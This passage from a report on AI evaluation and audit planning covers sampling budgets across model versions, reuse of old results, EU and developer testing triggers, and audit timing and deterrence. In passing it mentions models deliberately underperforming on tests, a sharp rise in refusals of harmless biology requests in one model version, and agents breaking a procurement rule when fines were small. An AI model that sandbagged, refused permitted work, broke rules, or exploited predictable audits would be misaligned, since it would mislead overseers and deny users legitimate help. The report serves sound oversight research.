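exp(−total sensitivity between the threshold and the true level)

In the paper's examples, the threshold is level 5 and each new system is one level more dangerous than the last. The sensitivities in the table follow from the published results and are only illustrative.

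| Test sensitivity | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 levels |
| 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 levels |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 levels |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 levels |

Weak tests work surprisingly well if they cover every level, because there are many chances to detect a system that keeps improving. They do much worse when coverage stops just past the threshold. The average delay is slightly shorter in the last row than in the second row only because it excludes the 41% of cases that are never detected.

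Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed testing budget between the level that current systems seem to have reached and the threshold. They find that if all the tests are near the current level, the estimate of that level falls further and further behind, because each round of tests is based on an earlier estimate that was already too low. An evaluator who tests only at the threshold sees no trend on the way there, and may cut the testing budget because nothing seems to be happening.

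For example, suppose the evaluator's budget allows a total sensitivity of 5, and a system reaches level 7. Spreading the tests evenly over all ten levels leaves a 37% chance of failing to detect that the system has passed level 5. Concentrating them on levels 5 to 7 cuts this to 0.7%, but gives no warning before the system reaches level 5. Splitting the sensitivity equally between the levels below 5 and levels 5 to 7 gives an 8% chance of missing it, and lets the evaluator follow the system's progress.

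Repeating old tests adds almost no information in this model, since a test keeps giving the same result until someone changes it. New information comes from newly written tests or from tests of levels the system has just reached.

Several things can make the estimate too low or too late. Competition between companies shortens the time for building tests, and systems may deliberately underperform on them. Danger may also rise suddenly after a long period of slow growth. People under deadline pressure may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm, or report risks only after applying safeguards that don't yet work well. A late start makes these problems worse because the evaluator has less time to build the tests and knows less about the trend.

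Bova and colleagues haven't fitted the model to real evaluations, which they say would be hard. Nobody knows how sensitive existing tests are, real tests do raise false alarms, and dangers don't fall neatly on one scale. The model also assumes that a new test's misses are independent of the old tests' misses, which is optimistic. Its advice to test at more than one level still seems sound, but its numbers shouldn't be used to set a budget.

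### Heavy testing first, equal shares or a reserve

The table compares some plans for the evaluator with 2,000 checks and four versions. It uses the drift formula and assumes a failure rate of about 5%. A small change means a drift of half a percentage point, and a rebuild means old results are useless.

| Plan | Checks on each version | Standard error if all changes are small | Standard error on version 3 if it is a rebuild | Checks left |
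|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy first | 1,400, then 200 each | Rises from 0.6 to 0.8 points | 1.5 points | None |
| Equal shares | 500 each | Falls from 1.0 to 0.6 points | 1.0 point | None |
| Reserve | 500, then 100 each | About 1.0 point throughout | 1.0 point, using 400 from the reserve | 1,200, or 800 after a rebuild |

Testing the first version heavily gives good estimates while later changes stay small, but it leaves the evaluator with too few checks after a rebuild. Dividing the budget equally is safe but wasteful, because by the fourth version the estimates are much more precise than the original target.

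Keeping a reserve is usually the best plan. It meets the 1-point target in both cases and leaves at least 800 checks for new kinds of test. If the evaluator holds all of these checks back until the end of the year, there may be no version left to use them on. One way to avoid this is to release a third of the reserve for new tests each time a later version passes without trouble.

There are still good reasons to spend more at the beginning. The first version may have the most users or stay in use the longest. Work such as writing test items or measuring how reliable the judges are also keeps its value better than the checks themselves. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that rules for dividing work between a cheap judge and an expert can transfer well from earlier models to new ones, so the evaluator may not have to relearn them for each version.

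### When drift is unknown or jumps

All these savings depend on q, which the evaluator doesn't know and can't estimate well from past versions. With 475 checks on each version, sampling error alone makes successive estimates differ by about 1.4 points, so three or four releases aren't enough to show that the true drift is only half a point.

The amount of drift can also change suddenly from one update to the next. *RefusalBench* (2026) put the same 141 prompts about biological research to three successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each. Almost nothing changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6. Version 4.7 mostly refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had mostly answered, and no prompts changed in the other direction. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. An evaluator who had estimated drift from the first update would have greatly underestimated it for the second.

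Setting q too low does more damage than setting it too high. Suppose the evaluator assumes a drift of half a point, makes 95 checks, and gives the old estimate 80% of the weight. If the failure rate has jumped from 5% to 10%, the combined estimate will be about 6% on average, with a calculated standard error of 1 point. If the rate stays at 10%, the estimate will still be only about 7.4% two versions later. In contrast, assuming a drift of 2 points when it is really half a point only wastes 285 checks per version.

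One reply is that a small random sample of every version will reveal a jump in the failure rate. This works only if the evaluator examines the new sample by itself before combining it with other data. If the failure rate is still 5%, 95 checks will find nine or more failures only 4.8% of the time, so nine is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. The table shows how often a sample would reach it.

| New failure rate | Chance that 95 checks raise the alarm |
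|---|---|
| 7% | 22% |
| 8% | 35% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 12% | 82% |
| 15% | 96% |

The reply is therefore only partly right. Ninety-five checks will usually detect a jump of 7 points or more, and would almost certainly have caught the change in Claude's refusals. They will usually miss a rise from 5% to 7%, which adds 20,000 failures per million requests. With 380 checks, the evaluator could detect a rise to about 8% with the same 80% reliability.

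An alarm should lead to more checks before anyone draws a conclusion. Adding 380 checks from the reserve brings the new version up to a full sample of 475. The chance of a false alarm is 4.8%, so false alarms use only about 18 extra checks per version on average.

The evaluator can also look for jumps without paying experts. *RADE* suggests replaying old requests and counting how often the type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a refusal. In the Claude comparison, the usual outcome changed for none of the 141 prompts at the first update and for 23 at the second. Replaying 95 of the 141 would have shown about 15 of those changes. This measure misses changes in answer quality, and a changed outcome may be an improvement, so it can only show where to look.

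A small sample from every version is better than a large sample from every third version, because trends can reverse in the versions skipped. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that in three model families, the gap between how much code worked and how much was also secure widened at the middle release and then narrowed. Comparing only the first and newest releases would have suggested steady improvement.

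The evaluator may not know a new version exists. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that some of the names customers use to request a model always lead to the latest release. Google says this of its "auto-updated" Gemini name, and Anthropic says that its convenience names change over time. An evaluator should ask for a fixed version where the developer offers one, and record which version produced each result. Six of the nine companies in the study publish safety comparisons between successive versions, which can help the evaluator decide which updates deserve a larger sample.

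None of this works for rare failures. If a dangerous failure goes from almost never happening to occurring once in 1,000 outputs, 95 random checks have only a 9% chance of finding one. An evaluator worried about such a failure can't rely on the random sample to reveal it, and has to spend part of the budget on tests aimed at it for each version.

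## When old results can stand in for new tests

An evaluator who makes 95 random checks on a new version and aims a few hundred more at new kinds of failure relies on old results for everything else. The drift formula gives an old failure rate less weight when versions tend to differ more, but it doesn't show whether last spring's test of a safety filter is still valid, or whether a law firm can trust a review process it tested on the previous model. To answer these questions, the evaluator has to work out what the old result depended on and whether any of that has changed.

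### What has to match

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses *projectibility* to mean whether a result justifies a particular claim about unchecked cases. A result about one version of a system supports a claim about the next if five things match, or if separate evidence shows any difference is harmless. The table applies these five criteria to a customer-service system.

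| What has to match | Example of a change that reopens the question |
|---|---|
| Object: the model with its instructions, tools and safeguards | The developer replaces the model |
| Population: the cases the claim covers | The company starts serving customers in Spain |
| Conditions: settings and working procedures | Reviewers get half as long for each reply |
| Outcome: what counts as a failure | A new judge applies stricter rules |
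| Period: the time the claim covers | The product database is a year older |

The evidence an evaluator still needs depends on what has changed since the old tests. If only the customers have changed, the evaluator can sample requests from the new customers and keep the other results. If the model has changed, any earlier result about its behaviour may no longer hold.

Reynolds illustrates this with invented results for an application that drafts legal memos, which lawyers then review. The firm accepts a defect rate of up to 3% after review. In 200 memos about termination clauses, one defect remains after review. The upper limit on the defect rate is therefore 2.35%, so the firm can use the application for such memos. Reynolds gives no estimate for a later version of the model or the legal database, and marks the claim "unresolved". The firm can keep the components fixed or commit in advance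 to retesting when they change.

The drift formula is more lenient because it gives old results some weight after an update. This is reasonable for an estimate that new checks will correct, but less so for a promise to clients that fewer than 3% of memos are defective, since there may be no further checks until something goes wrong.

Results about human review need particular care, because better systems may make errors that are harder to notice. Suppose 20% of the old version's draft memos have defects and reviewers catch 90% of them, so 2% of memos reach clients with a defect. The new version has defects in only 10% of its drafts, so the firm expects the final rate to fall to 1%. But the old version mostly invented citations, while the new one mostly leaves out important cases, and reviewers catch only 60% of its defects. As a result, 4% of memos reach clients with a defect, twice the old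 rate.

### When reuse is as good as retesting

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, give four conditions under which reusing old results leads to the same release decision as rerunning every check:

- The list of things each check depends on is complete.
- Each item on the list has a digital fingerprint or an agreed test of equivalence, so that a change is visible.
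- The check always gives the same verdict on the same inputs, or the old and new results go through the same statistical rule.
- Nobody can release the system without a valid, passing result for every required check.

These conditions are hard for an AI model to meet. Every test of the model's behaviour depends on the model, so replacing the model invalidates them all. Exact reuse helps mainly when the developer changes something around the model. For example, if ordinary software blocks payments above $1,000, an inspection of that software remains valid after the developer rewrites the model's instructions.

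It's also hard to list everything a check depends on. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 commits, or saved sets of changes, from 714 public projects that use Data Version Control. This tool splits the work of building a model into stages and reruns a stage only when one of its listed inputs has changed. The table compares several rules for deciding what to rerun.

| What triggers a rerun | Runs avoided | Commits that reused an outdated result | The same, counting changes to the software environment |
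|---|---|---|---|
| A change to a listed input | 83.4% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| The same, or a change to any code the stage imports | 81.6% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The same, or a change to the software environment | 73.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| A change to a listed input, and everything after an unlisted change | 45.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Under the tool's own rule, 31% of the projects reused an outdated result at least once. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 40 of these cases by hand and found a real missing dependency in 36, but only 14 of the changes were likely to have affected the result. This suggests that about 1.2% of all commits reused a result that may well have been wrong. Outdated results were most common in evaluation stages, where they made up 4.9% of reused results.

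One case involved the software that Cook County, Illinois, uses to value homes for tax. In January 2024, a developer corrected one line in the script that measures how even and fair the valuations are. The script had been capping certain values at 1 instead of keeping them from falling below 1. The project didn't list the script as an input, so the tool would have kept the old measurements. The replay found outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits before the maintainers added the scripts to the list, and in none of the 141 afterwards.

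Random reruns are a weak substitute for a complete list of dependencies. If the evaluator reruns 10% of reused checks, there is a 35% chance that no rerun will expose a missing dependency that matters in ten releases. In the replay, adding each missing dependency after a rerun exposed it cut the reuse of outdated results by at most 22%. Automatically listing all imported code from the start cut it by 87%.

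### How small errors add up

A test that is reliable enough for one release may not be reliable enough for ten. Suppose each new version is worse than the last, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it anyway. Over ten releases, the chance that at least one worse version passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, though it is lower if only some of the versions are worse. The evaluator can keep the total chance below 5% by allowing only a 0.5% chance of passing a worse version at each release. This takes nearly twice as many checks per version if a good version's chance of passing is to stay at 80%.

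The 5% figure also applies only if evaluators require evidence that a new version is good enough before they approve it. Many instead approve a version unless its results are significantly worse than the old version's. With 500 checks on each version and a failure rate that rises from 5% to 6%, they will approve the worse version about 83% of the time.

Tolerated losses also accumulate. If an evaluator accepts a rise of 1 percentage point in the failure rate for each release, ten such rises will take the rate from 5% to 15%, even though every version passed.

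If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last approved one, quality can decline with every approval. Drug researchers call this *biocreep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied the same problem in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their simulations, biocreep regularly occurred under approval rules that didn't limit the error rate, while rules with a limit controlled bad approvals without blocking many useful updates.

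The simplest protection is to compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. With 500 checks on each version, a rise of 1 point is about 0.7 standard errors, too small to distinguish from noise. The full rise from 5% to 15% is more than five standard errors, and the evaluator would notice it long before the tenth release. But if the failure rate first falls to 2%, it can later triple without exceeding the original limit of 6%. The evaluator should therefore move the reference when a version is clearly better, but never when one is slightly worse.

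### Limiting errors across all releases

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, study agents that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools. They use a test called TRUST to decide whether to keep each rewrite. The method sets a single limit for the whole series on the *false evolution rate*, which is the expected share of accepted rewrites that make the system worse by at least a chosen amount.

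TRUST uses the betting approach described earlier, in which the evaluator starts with $1 and accepts an update once the money has grown enough. The amount required depends on how much of the error budget remains and how many updates have already passed:

permitted error in this round = (share of the budget used this round) × (updates accepted so far + 1)

For example, suppose the limit is 10% over ten rounds, so each round uses 1% of it. The money has to reach $100 before the first update can pass. After four accepted updates, the permitted error is 5% and the next update needs only $20. The requirement falls because one mistake among five accepted updates is a smaller share than one mistake out of one. Limiting the chance of *any* bad update to 10% would require $100 in every round, and would probably block more good ones. (In the full method, a language model also gives promising updates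 a larger share of the budget.)

The experiments covered two models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. A simple rule accepted any update with a higher score, and 45.6% of the updates it accepted were inferior, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. The largest fall from an earlier peak in performance averaged 5 percentage points under the simple rule and 0.05 points under TRUST. TRUST also achieved higher final scores than the other statistical methods.

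The guarantee is less reassuring for an evaluator of major releases. It concerns the share of accepted updates that are errors, which means little when there are only four updates a year, and it ignores how much damage a bad one does. Losses below the chosen amount don't count as errors, so they can add up. If the evaluator tolerates any loss smaller than 1 point, ten accepted updates could lower the score by almost 10 points without a single "false evolution", so the evaluator still needs a fixed reference.

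### Using the same test items again

Scores become too optimistic when a developer uses the same items to choose between versions and to judge the winner. Suppose a developer makes 20 candidates, all with a failure rate of 5%, and tests each on the same 500 items. If their results vary independently, the best of them will appear to have a failure rate of about 3.2%. On new items, its rate will be about 5% again. An evaluator who uses 3.2% as the reference for the next version may then reject an equally good successor.

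The problem grows when the developer changes the system in response to the results. Some changes fix a general weakness and others help only on the tested items, but both kinds improve the score.

Gao and colleagues correct for this by demanding stronger evidence when a test item has appeared before. In percentage points, the average difference between new and old scores has to exceed

−(tolerated loss) + 2 × (chance that the item is a repeat) × (correction for reuse)

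before it counts in the update's favour. With a tolerated loss of 1 point and a correction of 2 points, an update tested entirely on new items can count as acceptable if its score falls by less than 1 point. If half the items are repeats, it has to gain more than 1 point, and if they all are, it has to gain more than 3.

The correction is hard to choose because the guarantee holds only if reuse inflates scores by no more than the evaluator assumed, and nobody knows the true inflation in advance. It is safer to keep some items secret and replace them once the developer has seen the results. The evaluator can still repeat the other items to compare versions, as in the sampling plans that replace only part of the sample each time.

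### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a formal rule about when one model's assessment can reduce the work of assessing another. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The rule is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* and applies to models that could pose "systemic" risks, such as helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

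The developer begins with a *safe reference model*. This must either have been on the market before the EU published the code in July 2025, or have completed the code's full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about the model's design and behaviour, and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

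- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model's scores on light-weight benchmarks, for both general and risk-related capabilities, are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference. The developer may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk materially, and has no other good reason to think the risk has risen.

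If a new model meets these conditions for a risk, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) waives the independent outside evaluation it otherwise requires for that risk. The developer also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can skip the six-monthly update to its safety report. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of that report. The developer still has to identify the risks and justify its use of the rule to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

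The idea is sensible, since a weaker version of a well-tested model shouldn't need the same scrutiny. But light-weight benchmarks may be too imprecise to show that a model is no more capable. On a benchmark of 200 questions, with scores around 80%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 4 points if their results are unrelated. A new model that is really 4 points better would then score no higher than the reference about 16% of the time. The code requires a safety margin for measurement error but doesn't specify its size.

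A model released before the code can also serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment. The code is unclear on whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of minor increases could add up the same way tolerated losses do. Comparing every model with the last one that was independently evaluated would prevent this.

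### When developers have to test again

For most changes, the code relies on the developer to notice when its earlier safety case may no longer hold. A developer has to update its report if the model's capabilities or behaviour change materially, for example through more training, new tools or more computing power per task. It also has to do so after a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, evidence that the earlier tests were misleading, or a substantial improvement in testing methods. A developer that changes the model deliberately has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

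The code also requires each developer to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. A developer can skip the update if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable one is less than a month from release. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of time or training.

Anthropic's rules have moved away from fixed testing steps. Its first policy, in 2023, required tests every three months. Anthropic says in its version history that it once finished three days late, which gave staff time to improve the tests. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. A model met that standard if it had a fourfold increase in effective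 computing power, a measure that includes better algorithms, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, replacing these steps with periodic reports. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Under the policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some internal ones. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

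Whether a new model needs its own analysis depends partly on which earlier models it is compared with. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared new models with those in the latest risk report. The comparison now also includes models that Anthropic has analysed elsewhere, such as in the document that accompanies a release. Several small improvements can still add up to a significant one if Anthropic doesn't analyse the models in between. But each publicly analysed model becomes part of the comparison for the next, so a series of small, analysed improvements might not trigger another analysis until the regular report.

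Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also uses experience with earlier models as one argument that the current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. It lists the possibility of sudden changes in capabilities or behaviour as a limitation. This caveat is right, because a long record of safe models is weak evidence about the first model that differs sharply from them.

Other developers have used both kinds of trigger. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework relied more on changes. It covered new frontier models, smaller updates that brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and deployment changes that made an earlier assessment no longer applicable.

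### Calendar triggers and change triggers

The main advantage of a change trigger is that the evaluator can test an update before anyone uses it. It also avoids repeating work when nothing has changed. But someone has to notice the change and decide whether it is large enough to matter. That person often works for the developer, who has an incentive to call an update minor. Even an honest developer may not know which changes matter, as the Cook County script shows.

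A calendar trigger doesn't depend on that judgment. It catches unannounced updates, gradual changes in how people use a system, and small losses that have accumulated over several versions. But these problems can go undetected until the next scheduled test. Suppose a system handles 4 million requests a year, and its failure rate jumps from 5% to 10% at a random point between six-monthly tests. On average, the next test will be three months away, and the system will produce about 50,000 extra failures before then. Fixed dates can also encourage rushed tests, as Anthropic found, and they let the audited party prepare.

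A trigger based on capability could easily have missed the sudden rise in refusals of harmless biology requests with Claude Opus 4.7, described earlier, because a model can refuse many more requests without becoming more capable. A six-monthly test would have caught it, but perhaps months late. The EU's triggers include changes in behaviour, but a developer can act on such a change only after finding it. An update that made a model refuse far fewer dangerous requests would be just as easy to miss, and much more serious.

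The best plan keeps the earlier schedule, with a small test on every version and a full test after a rebuild or an alarm, and adds a maximum time between full tests in case neither occurs. With four versions a year and a full test at least every six months, the evaluator might make 475 checks on each of the first and third versions and 95 on each of the others. That uses 1,140 of the 2,000 checks and leaves 860 for alarms and new kinds of test. Each full test should also compare the new version with the last one that had a full test, because two declines that are each small enough to accept may together be too large.

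## How often to audit when the audited party can react

Fixed test dates give a developer time to prepare, while the chance of a surprise check can deter bad work. Sampling theory leaves out both effects because it treats the failure rate as fixed. When the developer can react, the failure rate depends partly on how the evaluator audits, and an audit that finds nothing may still have been worth its cost if the prospect of it deterred bad work.

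### The lowest audit rate that deters cheating

Suppose a contractor reviews an AI system's replies before customers see them, and can save money by approving some without reading them. Let G be the gain from skipping one review and P the penalty if an audit catches it, in which case the contractor also loses the gain. If the evaluator audits a share a of the reviews, the average profit from skipping one is

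(1 − a) × G − a × P

This is zero or less when

a ≥ G / (G + P)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 9, the lowest audit rate that makes cheating unprofitable is 10%. If audits miss half of the cheating they examine, the rate has to double to 20%. If each audit also has a 10% chance of wrongly penalising an honest review, the rate rises to about 24%, because the threat of a penalty deters cheating less when honest work can be penalised too.

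The larger the penalty, the less the evaluator has to audit. If the contractor only has to give back the gain, P is zero and the evaluator has to audit everything. A penalty equal to the gain requires an audit rate of 50%, and one 99 times the gain requires 1%.

Checking 500 random outputs gives about as good an estimate of the error rate for a million outputs as for 50,000. Deterrence depends on the chance that any given output is checked, which is 1% for 50,000 outputs but only 0.05% for a million. A rate of 0.05% deters cheating only if the penalty is at least about 2,000 times the gain. That can be realistic, because a contractor who saves 50 cents by skipping a review may be risking a $100,000 contract.

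But the contractor can lose the contract only once. After skipping 10,000 of a million reviews, the contractor already has a 99% chance of being caught by the 500 checks, so it gains by skipping another and takes on almost no extra risk. A penalty that grows with the number of bad reviews found would avoid this.

The formula assumes that the audited party has some idea of the odds and cares about the penalty. That's plausible for a contractor, or for a developer who could lose customers or a licence. For an AI model, audits during training can change its reward and, through that, its behaviour. In use, its instructions may mention audits, which may or may not change what it does.

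### Scheduled or random audits

The threshold gives the rate of auditing but not the timing. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, consider a firm whose income depends on its reputation for quality. Effort makes good quality more likely, and a regulator can learn the current quality only by paying for an inspection. They find that scheduled reviews are best when the regulator mainly wants information, and random inspections are best when it mainly wants the firm to make an effort.

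Scheduled reviews are better than randomly timed ones for gathering information because an inspection soon after the last one reveals very little. The regulator's uncertainty about a firm's quality grows with time, and a fixed interval lets it grow before the next inspection. Random timing wastes some inspections on firms whose quality the regulator already knows.

Random inspections encourage steadier effort than scheduled ones because a firm that knows the date has a strong reason to work hard just before it and little reason just after. Economists call this pattern *window dressing*. The cheapest way to keep the firm working all the time is to make an inspection equally likely every week, however recent the last one was. For example, a 2% chance each week gives an average of 50 weeks between inspections.

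When both aims matter, Varas and colleagues recommend a mixture. After each inspection, a firm gets a fixed "holiday" from further inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest on a list, where each has the same chance of being inspected every week.

The holiday is fairly safe in their theory because quality persists, so neglect during the holiday may still show up later. The quality of a chatbot's replies need not persist. If a contractor approves bad replies in March, June's replies may still be good, and an evaluator who looks only at June's will miss the bad ones. The evaluator can solve this by keeping records and sampling from all replies since the last audit. The contractor then has no safe period, even if it knows the audit date.

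Random auditing can also spread a small budget too thinly. Varas and colleagues mention earlier work by the economist Edward Lazear, who concluded that monitoring should be predictable when it is very expensive. This can make sense because of the threshold. If deterring the contractor takes a 10% audit rate and the evaluator can afford only 2%, audits spread over all the replies deter no cheating. Suppose the evaluator instead announces that all the audits will fall on medical questions, which make up a fifth of the replies. The audit rate there is then 10%, and the contractor has no reason to cheat on those questions. The other four-fifths of the replies are unprotected, as they would be if the audits were spread over everything.

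The best timing for inspections also depends on what the effort is meant to achieve. Suppose an inspection can reveal past shirking, and anyone caught loses the project. If the project ends with a breakthrough, such as the invention of a new safety test, shirking delays the end. A shirker will probably still be on the project at the inspection date and have a lot to lose, so inspecting on fixed dates deters shirking at the lowest cost.

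Much of the work of keeping an AI system safe is preventing breakdowns, for example by keeping a safety filter working. Shirking on this kind of work may end the project before a distant inspection arrives, so a distant date is a weak threat. Random inspections deter shirking better for the same money, because one might come tomorrow. But if shirking doesn't always leave evidence, a second inspection soon after the first will probably give the same result, so it makes sense to leave a gap before the random inspections start again.

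### Evidence from nursing homes

The best field evidence on predictable audits comes from American nursing homes. State inspectors must visit each home without warning at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. But 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one, so staff can relax for months after an inspection and estimate when to prepare for the next.

In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) measured what nursing homes did between inspections, which researchers usually can't observe. They combined daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 with data on the use of restraints and antipsychotic drugs into an index of effort. They then compared each home's effort at different points in the inspection cycle, and did the same for its patients' survival using records from 2013 to 2019.

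Effort stayed fairly high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check whether the home had corrected its faults. It then fell to a low level and rose again as the next inspection became likely. Survival followed the same pattern. A one-standard-deviation increase in effort was associated with 5.4% lower mortality over four weeks, although the usual swings in effort were much smaller than one standard deviation.

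The researchers found no change in the survival predicted from patients' condition on admission, so homes were probably not admitting healthier patients at certain times. Homes raised their effort sooner in states with shorter inspection cycles, which is good evidence that they were reacting to the risk of inspection.

Gandhi and colleagues used these patterns to simulate other inspection schedules. Lives saved are counted relative to having no inspections, and information is the share of the variation in quality that the regulator knows about in an average week.

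| Inspections | Lives saved a year | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Completely unpredictable | 978 | 54.8% |
| On a fixed, known date | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current timing, 25% more inspections | 1,112 | 58.9% |

Making inspections unpredictable would save about as many extra lives as carrying out 10% more of them (12% in the study's 2025 version). But unpredictable timing loses 1.5 of the 9.6 points of information that depend on recent inspections, or about a sixth. The loss looks smaller as a share of all the information because about 47 more points concern lasting differences between homes, which the regulator would learn in the long run under any timing.

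The rise and fall in effort was observed, but the 92 extra lives are a prediction about a system that nobody has tried. It depends on the finding that a little inspection risk raises effort a lot, while further risk adds less and less, so spreading the risk evenly produces more total effort.

Reactions to inspections also distort what inspectors find. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, conclude that inspection ratings probably don't measure a nursing home's absolute quality, though they do predict which homes are better than others. An evaluator who audits on a date suppliers know in advance should likewise expect to underestimate failure rates, though the ranking of suppliers may still be useful.

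The general pattern probably carries over to contractors, and to developers deciding how many people to put on safety work, but the 10% figure shouldn't be applied to them. Nursing homes found it costly to change staffing quickly, so they began preparing weeks before an inspection, and patients benefited somewhat. An AI company can change a setting the night before a test and reverse it the day after, so a predictable test date could do even more harm. However, an AI company can keep a complete record of its system's outputs, which would let auditors check past behavior, whereas nursing inspectors can't go back and watch last month's care.

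The evaluator needs some surprise audits to check things that don't leave a record. The schedule of full tests at least every six months left 860 of the year's 2,000 checks unused. A 10% chance each week of a surprise audit of 50 outputs would use about 260 of them.

### Sharing out a fixed number of audits

Many evaluators have a fixed staff and a deadline, so they can't add an audit whenever they become suspicious. How well audits deter a false claim then depends on how many other claims need auditing. If an evaluator can do four audits, each suspicious claim has a 50% chance of being audited when there are eight of them, but only a 5% chance when there are 80.

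In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) work out how best to use a fixed number of audits when several parties each want as much of something as they can get. For example, 20 contractors might claim payment for hours worked when the evaluator can verify only four claims. The best policy sets a cutoff, say 10 hours. Anyone who claims less is paid for 10 hours without an audit, and anyone who claims more enters a pool for random audits.

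Suppose eight contractors claim 30 hours each, so half of them face an audit. The evaluator pays audited contractors for the full 30 hours if they were honest and nothing if they weren't, and pays unaudited contractors for only 20 hours. Someone who has hardly worked would therefore average 10 hours' pay by lying, no better than the basic amount. An honest contractor would average 25 hours' pay and would prefer to be audited.

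The policy is a little unfair to honest contractors who aren't audited, but it makes up for the shortage of audits. It may also leave some audits unused, since checking contractors who claimed less than the cutoff achieves nothing. If the evaluator could buy audits one at a time, the number bought would depend on the number of large claims. Brzustowski and Erlanson show that the difference between buying audits this way and fixing their number in advance disappears as the number of contractors grows. With thousands of contractors, the evaluator can predict how many large claims will arrive and hire the right number of auditors in advance.

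### Paying auditors who find nothing

Auditors also respond to incentives. Paying them for each violation they catch can drive good auditors out of business, as Bova et al. (2024) show in *Both eyes open* with a simulated market of 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. Good auditors pay for better tools and often catch unsafe development, while poor ones spend less and catch nothing. The government can't tell them apart, but the companies can, and some behave safely only when they face a good auditor.

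Once companies stop cutting corners, a good auditor has nothing to catch, earns no reward and still has to pay for the tools. Over time, auditors copy whoever earns the most, so good auditing disappears and companies go back to cutting corners. Paying every auditor the same amount doesn't help, because bad auditors still have lower costs.

Bova et al. recommend "Vigilant Incentives", where auditors are paid for every audit unless there is evidence that they missed something they should have caught. For example, suppose good auditing costs an extra $100,000, and the government can prove a quarter of the cases in which a poor auditor missed unsafe work. A poor auditor then keeps 75% of the payment on average, so good auditing is more profitable only if the payment is above $400,000. If the government could prove half of the misses, the threshold would fall to $200,000. The government could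 prove more misses by planting known failures for auditors to find.

This theory has no supporting data, and it assumes that companies know how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave. The benefit was weaker with only 10 AI companies in the market, which is worrying because only a few companies build the most advanced systems. Stronger auditing can also slow companies down unnecessarily when the risks are low.

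### What models do when told about audits

In several experiments, researchers have told language models about audits and observed how they behaved. The most direct test is in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), where twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation that required the company to use suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Some prompts also described enforcement, from an "unlikely" audit with a $2,400 fine to a "likely" audit with a $7,200 fine.

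The company would pay the fine but keep its saving, so the audit rate needed for deterrence is the saving divided by the fine. That is 100% for the small fine and 33% for the large one. An assistant that only minimised cost would therefore break the rule when the fine was small. It would also break the rule when nobody mentioned a fine, but most of the models complied in that case. The table shows how often five of them complied.

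| Model | Rule as an order, no fine mentioned | Rule as an order, small fine | Rule as a neutral fact, no fine mentioned | Rule as a neutral fact, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

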